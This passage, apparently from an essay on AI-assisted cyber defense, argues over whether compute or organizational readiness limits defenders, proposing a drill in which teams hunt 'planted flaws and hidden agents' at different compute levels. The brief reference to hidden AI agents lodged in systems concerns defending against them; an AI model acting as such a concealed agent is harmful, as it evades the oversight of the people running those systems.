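Compute can also make up for some staff shortages. Defenders with spare chips could run several models on the same evidence and send people only the cases where the models disagreed. They could also test each repair thousands of times before an engineer looked at it. Both steps would let each engineer supervise more chips, but defenders would still have to persuade a hospital to install the repair.

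A drill could test whether compute or readiness is the tighter limit. A prepared team could search for planted flaws and hidden agents with 1,000 H100e, then repeat the search on similar systems with 2,000 and 10,000. If the number of repairs installed and agents removed rose almost in proportion to the compute, the claim that readiness is the tighter limit would be wrong for that team. If the number barely changed, the team would need to find out whether its models, tools, access or staff were limiting its results.

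Other evidence against the claim would be approved defenders waiting for chips, or AI companies rationing defensive models because they lacked capacity. Glasswing's figures could also count against it if they showed maintainers clearing the backlog and then waiting for models to find more flaws.
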